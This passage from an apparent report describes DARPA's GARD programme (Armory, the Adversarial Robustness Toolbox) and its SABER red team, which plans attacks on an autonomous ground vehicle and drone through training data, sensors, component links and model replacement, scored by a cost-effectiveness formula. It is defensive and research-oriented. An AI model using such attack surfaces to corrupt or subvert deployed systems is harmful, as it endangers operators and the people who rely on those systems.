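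DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's products but no scores against these goals. The products include Armory, a system for testing defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a collection of attacks and defences for developers; and a set of photographs of real adversarial patches. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek says that GARD built state-of-the-art defences and gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, by which time it was due to have ended.

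Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, did not expect it to produce a permanent solution. In the Open Source Initiative podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, he predicts that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other. If most developers use ART, somebody can write a defence against each new attack and everyone else can download it at once. Although GARD began by ruling out work on specific fixes, it also built a way to distribute them quickly, much like the Air Force's reprogramming system for electronic warfare.

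### SABER and the testing of fielded systems

DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team rather than developing defences. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, is that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on a battlefield remain largely unknown. Most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

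The red team will first try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and then to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to possible contractors, lists eight points at which an attacker could interfere with such a system, including the training data, the sensors, the links between components and the model itself. The certificates described earlier cover only changes to the model's input, so they offer no protection if an attacker corrupts the training data or replaces the model.

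SABER also counts what an attack costs. Bastian's formula for the red team's effectiveness is

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_1 D + \theta_2 T + \theta_3 C},$$

where D is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack has D = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4, so that R is 1.67. Halving the time raises R to 2. An attack that cut the vehicle's speed from 80 to 50 percent of normal, at the original time and cost, would have the same effect. Either change would meet the programme's target of a 20 percent improvement by the third of four experiments in each exercise.

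The tests should also give some idea of how much secrecy protects a real system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, and will test how stealthy the attacks are. The red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme's scope.

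DARPA awarded Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract dated February 1, 2026, according to BidPulsar, a website that republishes government contract notices. It awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million DARPA contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

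None of these announcements includes test results. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, nine months of tests on ground vehicles, and then nine months of tests on drones. If that schedule began with the February contracts, the ground vehicle tests would finish around the end of February 2027 and the drone tests around the end of November 2027.
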